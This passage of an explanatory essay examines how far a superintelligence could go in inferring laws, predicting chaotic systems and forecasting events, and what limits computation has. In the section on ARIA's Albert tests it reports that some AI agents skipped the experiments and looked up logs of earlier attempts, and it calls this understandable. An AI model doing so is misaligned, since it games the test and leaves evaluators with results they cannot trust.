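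Another reply is that a few images contain megabytes of data, while the equations of modern physics might fit into less than a kilobyte. The objection is that a hypothesis has to predict pixels, so it must also describe the camera, the planet, the apples and their arrangement. This extra description could be far longer than the laws, and a reasoner looking for the shortest complete explanation might choose worse laws if they made the rest simpler. Supporters guess that the extra description could still fit into a megabyte or so, though nobody in the discussion had calculated it. In that case, a gigabyte of varied video might be enough to infer the laws.

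Finding a pattern in data is also different from knowing what the data are about. Suppose an engineer records a machine's sensor readings as a stream of numbers. A clever outsider may discover that every fifth number changes smoothly, but can't tell whether those numbers are temperatures or distances without the calibration table. Similarly, an AI could find a daily pattern in an online shop's traffic without knowing whether it came from one customer's habits or a family sharing a tablet.

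A 2022 contest tested a small version of the story. Readers had two weeks to work out what had produced an unlabelled file, and they did it in two days. In the comments on *Contest: An Alien Message*, one reader spotted rules that linked each number to its neighbours. Another was disappointed by how easy the file was to decode, since it was a plain list of numbers in a standard computer format. The contest shows that people can recover a short program from its output, but the file came directly from the program, not from camera images of a garden.

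Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence would learn far more from a video than a person would. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its observations efficiently. But nothing in three ordinary video frames of a falling object favours relativity over simpler theories, so a machine that considered relativity would be relying on mathematical imagination.

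### The lowest possible error rate

The same reasoning applies when an AI has to pick one answer from a list. Robert Fano, a pioneer of information theory, proved in the 1950s that any method of guessing must make at least a certain share of errors. A simple form of his inequality is

P(error) ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ N

X is the thing to be guessed, one of N possibilities, and Y is the set of clues. H(X|Y) is the average number of bits about X that the clues leave unknown.

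In the shop with 1,048,576 equally likely customers, identifying one takes 20 bits. If the traces of a visit supply 12 of those bits, 8 are missing, and the inequality gives (8 − 1) / 20 = 0.35, so any AI that has to name a customer will be wrong at least 35% of the time. The error rate will often be much higher. For example, if the traces always leave 256 equally likely people, even the best guess is wrong 255 times out of 256. An error rate near 35% is possible only if the traces identify most customers completely and reveal almost nothing about the others.

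Intelligence can't lower this minimum, because calculation can't add information to the clues. General knowledge can help, such as knowing that people who buy boots often buy socks, but the inequality already allows for this because H(X|Y) measures only the information that someone who knew all the relevant probabilities would still lack.

This makes it hard to extend Yudkowsky's argument from physics to shopping. Every falling object obeys the same laws, so an AI can combine evidence from all of them, but the woman's purchase of a particular pair of socks on a particular Tuesday was a single event. If the shop sells 32,768 equally popular products, identifying the one she chose takes 15 bits of information. An AI could watch other customers for a century and get none of those bits unless their choices were connected with hers.

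### Can a model learn gravity by watching planets?

Sometimes a machine misses the answer even when the data contain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and training a small neural network to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

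The researchers then tested whether the network had learned the law behind the orbits. They trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet, had it predict that force in other cases, and used a separate program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was right. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on only one of the masses and not on distance.

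As a check, the team gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and its answers led to the correct law every time, so the force examples were good enough. The network had learned to continue the orbits without representing them in terms that would also work for forces.

Networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. When researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to choose legal moves and lost the rest. A model trained to predict a shopper's next click could likewise do well without keeping an accurate record of what is in the basket.

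The team also tried three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and models more capable than all three have since been released.

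*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the set-up. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, and at the start of training nothing indicated that label 3,000 was next to label 3,001. The network never fully learned which labels were near each other, so it had little chance of learning a law that depends on distance. The researchers gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

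The networks then learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 encoded the shape of the ellipse, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton, while one given only the last two encoded the gravitational force. The researchers measured this by checking how well they could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score. For force, the score was 0.999 with two positions and about 0.9 with 100.

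Two positions are enough because, in Newton's physics, a planet's position and velocity determine where it goes next, and two recent positions are enough to calculate both. A network that isn't given the rest of the ellipse has to use something like the force. This network predicted long stretches of orbit less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, because errors affected it more. Better predictions therefore don't always mean that a model has found the deeper law.

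This follow-up supports Yudkowsky in one respect, since the answer was already in the data and a better method found it. But the researchers chose the two-position limit because they knew how Newton's laws work, and they knew to look for force inside the network. The network didn't write down an equation. Both experiments also used networks that are tiny by current standards. The experiments test whether a learning method finds laws and can't show what a superintelligence would find.

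### Could an AI that had read only old books discover relativity?

Any leading AI model can explain relativity, because its training data covers the theory. To test whether a model could discover it, Demis Hassabis proposed training one only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People now call this the Einstein test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes several early attempts.

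The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. One output suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light particles. But the model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics books without connecting the observations.

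In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model that they trained on English texts from before 1931. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then, so researchers can't use talkie for Hassabis's test, but they can test it on later inventions. Given a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, models of this kind could write some very short ones. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encoded messages by shifting letters and wrote the one to decode them. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but this required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding.

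Keeping later knowledge out of the training texts is difficult. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his first term. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later text can get in because a 1925 book may have a preface from 1960 and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. The developers used a filter, but facts about the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. Hla's models had a similar problem. The description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version's training data included some texts from after 1900, and that this version starts from a cleaner one.

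Leaks make a success hard to trust, because a single paragraph about curved space could give the answer away. If a small model trained on garbled text fails to discover relativity, that doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail too. The Machina Mirabilis version with the cleaner data has only 3.3 billion parameters, and scanning errors in old books make the training texts worse. In one comparison that The Decoder reports, training on standard machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions did for the same amount of computing.

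### When the AI can choose its experiments

A scientist who suspects that gravity weakens with distance can go up a mountain and measure it, whereas a camera on a tripod only records what happens in front of it. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes tests of AI systems that could choose what to measure. The agency's system, Albert, explored five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules, deliberately unlike the laws of the real world so that remembering a textbook would not reveal them.

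Albert used several copies of a language model in different roles. One proposed hypotheses and experiments, another picked the most useful test, and a third carried it out with simulated instruments. They repeated this for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the rules of cause and effect. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the rules of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics world.

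These results count against the idea that language models can only repeat laws they have read. The scoring also favoured the models, because ARIA took the best of three attempts in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. Scores had risen sharply over about six months, and newer models have appeared since the test in June 2026.

Albert's simulated experiments were quick, but real ones can take months. In early runs, some agents skipped the experiments and looked for the logs of previous attempts. ARIA had to block access to these logs to keep the test fair, but calls the behaviour understandable because old logs are useful evidence. If a shop had kept its old orders, an AI running it would have the same reason to look for them.

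### Calculating from premises and finding them

AI does much better when someone supplies the starting point, as a physics test normally does. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-graded six widely used physics tests for AI models. They examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. After they corrected the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%.

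Solving a set problem is different from working out which assumptions to start from. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot find new starting assumptions for themselves. He distinguishes deduction, which works out the consequences of given rules, from induction, which finds general rules in many examples. To reach general relativity, Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein called this step a "jump" from experience to basic principles. There were too few observations for induction to produce the theory, and its basic principles couldn't be deduced because deduction starts from them. Zahavy concludes that language models could do Einstein's mathematics but are "structurally incapable" of the jump, and suggests that they need world models to give them something like physical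 experience.

So far, the distinction fits the evidence better than the word "structurally" does. Albert's language models had no physical experience, yet they invented explanations for unfamiliar behaviour and tested them. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan added that it was still combining ideas from existing mathematics, which he considers different from what Einstein did.

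Although Zahavy and Yudkowsky disagree about machines, both think Einstein reached relativity with very little data. He had few measurements that contradicted Newton, but he had Newton's theory, the equations of electromagnetism and Riemann's geometry, all of which rested on earlier people's work. An AI with three video frames of a falling apple would have none of these unless it had learned or reinvented them.

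A fair Einstein test would need a model as capable as today's best that had never read about relativity. There may not be enough old writing to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

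## How far ahead can any intelligence predict?

An AI that had discovered every law of physics might still be unable to predict where a pinball will be ten seconds from now. It would also need to know where the ball is and how fast it is moving, and no measurement is perfect. In many systems small errors stay small, but in others, which physicists call chaotic, they grow until the prediction is worthless. How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how fast the errors grow and on whether people want it to predict an outcome or bring one about.

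### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, analyzes a simplified game of pinball. Three disks form a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks as long as possible.

Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so they hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians). A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

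L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies an error by five or more. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, has become 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of the next disk might miss it.

Better instruments help little. If the player could measure the ball's position a million times more precisely, they could predict only eight or nine more bounces, since 5ⁿ = 1,000,000 when n is about 8.6. More thinking wouldn't add any, because the calculation is already simple geometry.

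The same pattern holds for chaotic systems in general, as long as the errors are still small:

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start and δ(t) is the error after time t. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors grow. If Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept, the prediction is useful until

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

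Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that nobody could locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the combined uncertainty in an object's position and velocity. His limit is too strict, because that minimum is smaller for heavier objects. An 80-gram steel ball could be located to within around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow a little over 20 bounces. The exact limit is uncertain but low, and real players would lose track much sooner because real balls and disks have rough surfaces.

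The predictor also has to allow for everything outside the table. The physicist Michael Berry's essay *The Electron at the End of the Universe* considers a box of gas disturbed only by the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe. According to *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), Berry calculated that the paths of the molecules would become unpredictable after about 50 collisions. For ideal billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table would make the paths unpredictable after six or seven. An AI could not isolate the table, because nothing blocks gravity. It could measure where the people are and correct for them, but this would gain only a few more collisions before smaller disturbances mattered.

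### Where the ceiling is low

These results concern details, such as the path of one molecule. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) accept that averages and probabilities often remain predictable in a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. But sometimes even the averages change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started.

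AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, machines have shown that the best human players were far from perfect. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a superintelligence could improve little on people by planning, though it might still react faster.

Human brains may be partly chaotic, like pinball. Some networks of neurons behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that errors usually multiply in less than a second. If so, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligence then couldn't test thousands of sales pitches on a copy of the woman in the online shop and pick one certain to work on her. But chaotic neurons can still produce predictable behavior, such as ordering the same coffee every morning.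 There is good evidence for chaos in small groups of neurons in some conditions, but much weaker evidence for chaos in people's decisions.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman extend the idea to careers, arguing that intelligence matters less in jobs with distant goals, where nobody can predict in detail. Swedish data show that doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Extra intelligence may help less in a chaotic setting, but the gains need not be close to zero. The Swedish data could mean only that politicians and executives need other qualities, such as charm.

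### Steering without predicting

People already plan successfully despite chaos. Pilots fly through turbulent air, and farmers harvest crops although nobody can forecast a whole season's weather. They succeed by finding the parts of the world that behave regularly. To show that a superintelligence could do little more, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all of these regularities, and the history of science gives little reason to believe they have.

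An intelligence can also get a result without predicting the path to it. As Heninger points out, professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. In other cases, engineers can remove the chaos. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough will hold it upright.

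Frequent small corrections can work too. Suppose a player could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path. If the path stays close to the middle of each disk, the error will grow to about 0.5 mm at the next disk, and another nudge will bring it back to 0.1 mm. The player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

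This is a good answer to the claim that chaos would make a superintelligence weak. It gives less support to the forecast that an AI could do anything on demand, because people also ask for facts about the future. Suppose a couple asks in January whether it will rain on their wedding day in June. An AI could solve their problem by booking a large tent, but that wouldn't tell them whether it will rain. Steering a system also requires repeated measurements, a way to push it, and permission to do so.

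### Are people already close to the limit?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looks for an answer in research on human experts. He accepts that prediction has limits, but says this doesn't show that people are near them.

In some professions, experience brings real skill. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those who perform poorly. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that intuition becomes reliable only when a field offers dependable clues and quick, clear feedback. An AI can read far more cases than any person,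 but it also needs clues connected with the outcome.

Sotala's best evidence that forecasting can be improved comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The most accurate volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most were not experts on the subjects. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find the poison polonium. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. He then considered each way it could have got there, including that someone had planted it after Arafat's death. Sotala suggests that an AI could research all such possibilities at once.

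This shows that most people in the contest were well below the limit, but not how close the superforecasters came to it. Sotala cites Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, approaches the limit through Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives:

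P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the data arrived, and P(H|D) is how likely it seems afterwards. Benthall lists four ways for an AI to predict better: calculate the formula more accurately, calculate it faster, start from a better prior, or get better data. An AI can't be more accurate than a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It also can't reason its way to a better prior, because the prior is whatever it believes before it sees any evidence. Further improvement must therefore come from better data and hardware.

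Benthall argued against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent very quickly just by rewriting its own program. The argument works for an AI with fixed hardware and no new data, once its calculations are close to perfect. But exact Bayesian calculations are far too slow for most real problems, so every practical system uses approximations, and better programs could keep improving these for a long time. The assumption of fixed resources also fails for an AI that can buy computers and run experiments. Benthall says the argument is not decisive.

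### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long thought that day-by-day forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested a stricter kind of limit. In pinball, better measurements always let you predict more bounces, until quantum mechanics interferes. In the atmosphere, errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from patterns 500 km wide to patterns 1,000 km wide, 2.5 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and so on, with the time halving each time the size halves. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, never exceeds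 ten days, even if the error starts with a butterfly disturbing the air. Measuring ever smaller swirls would add almost nothing to the length of a useful forecast. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts to only about 15 days outside the tropics.

They then tried to beat the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that had learned from past weather instead of using the equations of physics. They made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned the starting conditions against 32 days of weather. Those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met a common standard for useful forecasts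 for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts in time, because the tuning required knowing how the weather turned out. But the experiment shows that, with suitable starting conditions, GraphCast can follow large weather systems for about a month. The tuned conditions may be closer to the true state of the air, or they may just compensate for GraphCast's faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned conditions to another learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the improvement carried over, though Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned data.

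Errors also may not grow in these models as they do in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

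The researchers think the cause is the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. A model can learn the average effect of these movements without reproducing the errors they cause. The team also trained a model to work out earlier weather from later weather. It succeeded for 6.5 days, whereas physics-based simulations fail almost at once when run in reverse. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models also fail to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors.

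GraphCast might therefore show skill a month ahead because it is more predictable than the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their tuned forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of the same model. They suggest that small swirls may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz supposed. The two-week limit still holds in practice, but if someone found equally good starting conditions using only the observations available on the day of the forecast, that would show the limit came from our methods.

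### Predicting how a life will turn out

It is harder to test how predictable people's lives are than how predictable the weather is, because nobody has equations for lives. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many co-authors published in 2020. They had data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables. They asked 160 research teams to use any method they chose to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

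The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables did almost as well as the best entries, so more complex methods found little extra in the data.

In 2023 a team in Denmark and the United States tried using much richer records. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a diagnosis, and learns from these sequences much as a language model learns from words. It used national registers covering millions of Danes. It was better than the other methods the team tried at predicting which people would die within four years, but it still made many mistakes.

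Salganik and colleagues also returned to the American study and interviewed 40 of the families. In a 2024 paper, they concluded that many outcomes would remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex methods. Some causes were never in the survey, and others arose only after they had collected the data. A superintelligence with the same survey answers would lack the same facts. But these studies don't prove that lives are chaotic, and an AI that observed people much more closely might predict considerably better.

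### Are AI systems better than the best human forecasters?

Researchers can directly compare how well AI systems and people predict world events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives the same questions to its best human forecasters and to AI systems, which it calls bots. A score of zero means that the team of the ten best bots did as well as the human team, and a negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026) reports the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

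| Season | Bot team's score against the human team |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Individually, four of the ten human forecasters still beat every bot.

A second comparison gives a similar result. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a database could help answer even some of the harder questions, such as whether July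 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the result, but its objection is reasonable.

If AI systems forecast about as well as people, both could be near the limit, or the AI systems could be about to move ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a debate about this. A 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film earnings. Reeves infers from this that little predictable structure remains. The other side replies that sports leagues try to match teams evenly, which makes games unusually hard to predict. On the mostly political questions at Metaculus, the human professionals' advantage over simple guessing was about three times as large as the markets'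 advantage in football.

The post also estimates that when a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. These figures are little more than informed guesses, because they rest on loose analogies, including one with progress in computer chess. But they illustrate how an AI could be clearly better than every human forecaster and still be very uncertain about most open questions.

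### What will the visitor want next?

The woman in the online shop has just put the red shoes in her basket. Suppose the AI knows of 1,000 earlier visits that matched hers up to this point. Of those customers, 400 then went to the checkout, 250 looked at shoe polish, 150 looked at socks and 200 did something else. If nothing else distinguishes her from them, the AI's best guess is that she will go to the checkout, and it will be right about 40% of the time.

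This is still useful because the AI could prepare pages before she asks for them, so that she doesn't have to wait while they're generated. If it prepared the three most likely pages, it would have the right one ready about 80% of the time, though it would also generate at least two pages that she might never see. A better AI might improve on these figures by noticing that customers who hesitate over the price tend to leave, but it couldn't account for a wedding invitation that she receives by phone that evening.

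It is much harder to predict whether she will buy boots again next winter, because that depends on the weather, her income, and how well the previous pair lasts. The shop doesn't need to predict this far ahead for each customer. It can order stock based on the average demand of thousands of people, which is usually steadier than any one person's choices, and adjust the order as the season goes on.

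A shop can also influence what it is trying to predict. *The Structure of Opacity* notes more generally that announcing a prediction can change what people do. If the AI expects the woman to want boots and fills the page with them, she may buy a pair only because they were in front of her, and the prediction would look correct. To test it, the shop would have to leave the boots off the page for some similar customers and see how many searched for them anyway. Even then, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, a purchase would not prove that she was glad to have the boots. It may be easier to ask her what she is looking for, since her answer could include facts her clicks don't reveal.

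## Which limits on computation are proved and which are only assumed?

Asking the customer can supply a missing fact, but an AI that has all the facts may still have to calculate the answer, such as the shortest round for a delivery van with 100 addresses to visit. A large number of possible answers doesn't by itself prevent a machine from finding the best one. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible rounds, but existing programs usually find the shortest within seconds because they can discard huge groups of rounds without examining them.

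Mathematicians have proved some limits on computation, and others follow from physics. But many of the best-known limits were only beliefs that nobody had refuted, and AI models refuted several of them in the autumn of 2026. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could not calculate something therefore needs a better reason than that nobody has refuted the limit.

### A problem that no program can solve

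The firmest limit concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is unsolvable. A shop would want to know whether a new checkout program will stop before using it, because one that ran forever would leave customers looking at a frozen page.

Suppose a program, H, could always correctly determine whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's output is "stops", D runs forever. If the output is "runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no program can always correctly determine whether other programs will stop.

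The argument holds no matter how H works. A superintelligence running on a computer would be a program, so the argument applies to it too.

The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it may still be possible to find out whether a particular program stops. For example, a short program could search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it found any. Nobody knew for over 350 years whether such a search could succeed, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s and showed that the program would never stop. A superintelligence could presumably settle many cases that people can't.

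The shop can also avoid the problem by giving every loop in its checkout program a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that the program is certain to stop.

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle an observer could find out which by watching long enough. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

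### Lower bounds

Other problems can be solved, but mathematicians have proved that no method can solve them in fewer than a certain number of steps. Such a proof is called a lower bound. Suppose the shop wants to put 1,000 products, all with different prices, in order of price by comparing two at a time. The products could be in any of 1000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. To guarantee the right order, even a superintelligent AI would therefore need at least log₂(1000!) comparisons, which rounds up to 8,530.

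The shop could, however, sort the products without comparing their prices. If every price is a whole number of dollars up to 2,000, the shop can set out 2,000 numbered bins and put each product in the bin for its price. The proof is still correct, but it covers only methods that compare pairs of prices. Computer scientists call the set of steps a method may use a model of computation, and a lower bound holds only within its model.

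Some lower bounds on computing time apply to every possible program. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time any program needs to work out perfect play in chess on an n × n board grows exponentially with n. Their result describes how the time grows as the board gets bigger, so we can't use it to determine how hard chess is on the normal 8 × 8 board.

### The energy cost of trying every key

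Physics also puts a price on computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Now suppose a thief tries all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit encryption key, using a computer that erases only one bit per key:

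2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ J

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for about 10²² years. For a 128-bit key, the minimum is only about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly three days of the world's electricity. Landauer's limit alone would therefore not protect a 128-bit key, though real computers use far more energy to test each key than the limit requires.

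The limit also applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough information at each step to run backwards. Such a computer would avoid Landauer's minimum, but it would still have to take every step. A billion machines, each trying a billion billion keys a second, would need about 4 × 10⁴² years to try every 256-bit key.

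In 1996 Lov Grover published a method for quantum computers that searches N keys in roughly √N steps, which would cut 2²⁵⁶ steps to roughly 2¹²⁸. At a billion steps a second, one machine would still take about 10²² years. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do much better if it can only test keys.

But a cipher is a mathematical procedure, and a thief who studied it might find a way to calculate the key directly instead of testing keys. Neither Landauer's limit nor Bennett's proof rules this out, so the shop has to assume that no such shortcut exists.

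### P, NP and hardness assumptions

The most famous assumption of this kind concerns puzzles whose answers are easy to check. The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains one called satisfiability, which has a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its specified position. The puzzle is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than the number of atoms in the universe. Many practical problems in scheduling, chip design and cryptography can take this form.

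Anyone can check a proposed setting against a list of rules, but finding one that satisfies them all seems much harder. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the set of problems for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. If P and NP were the same, every puzzle with quickly checkable answers could also be solved fairly quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, November 2026) still treated it as an assumption.

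Experts have good reasons for such beliefs, since thousands of capable people have looked for fast methods and failed. But those failures are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find than about what people can find.

### What AI models found in autumn 2026

Within about two months, AI models changed what experts thought about six standard problems. The table gives the approximate number of steps for large n.

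| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | n², believed unbeatable apart from tiny savings | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: find the shortest distance between every two of n places | n³, believed unbeatable apart from tiny savings | n^2.9995 |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n log n, believed the best possible | Very slightly fewer |
| Satisfiability with n switches | Each extra switch multiplies the work by a fixed factor | The work grows more slowly than that |
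| Fourier transform of n measurements | n log n, with no general proof that this was the best possible | n√(log n), proved the best possible |
| Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers | n^2.371, with n² widely expected | n^2.25, proved the best possible |

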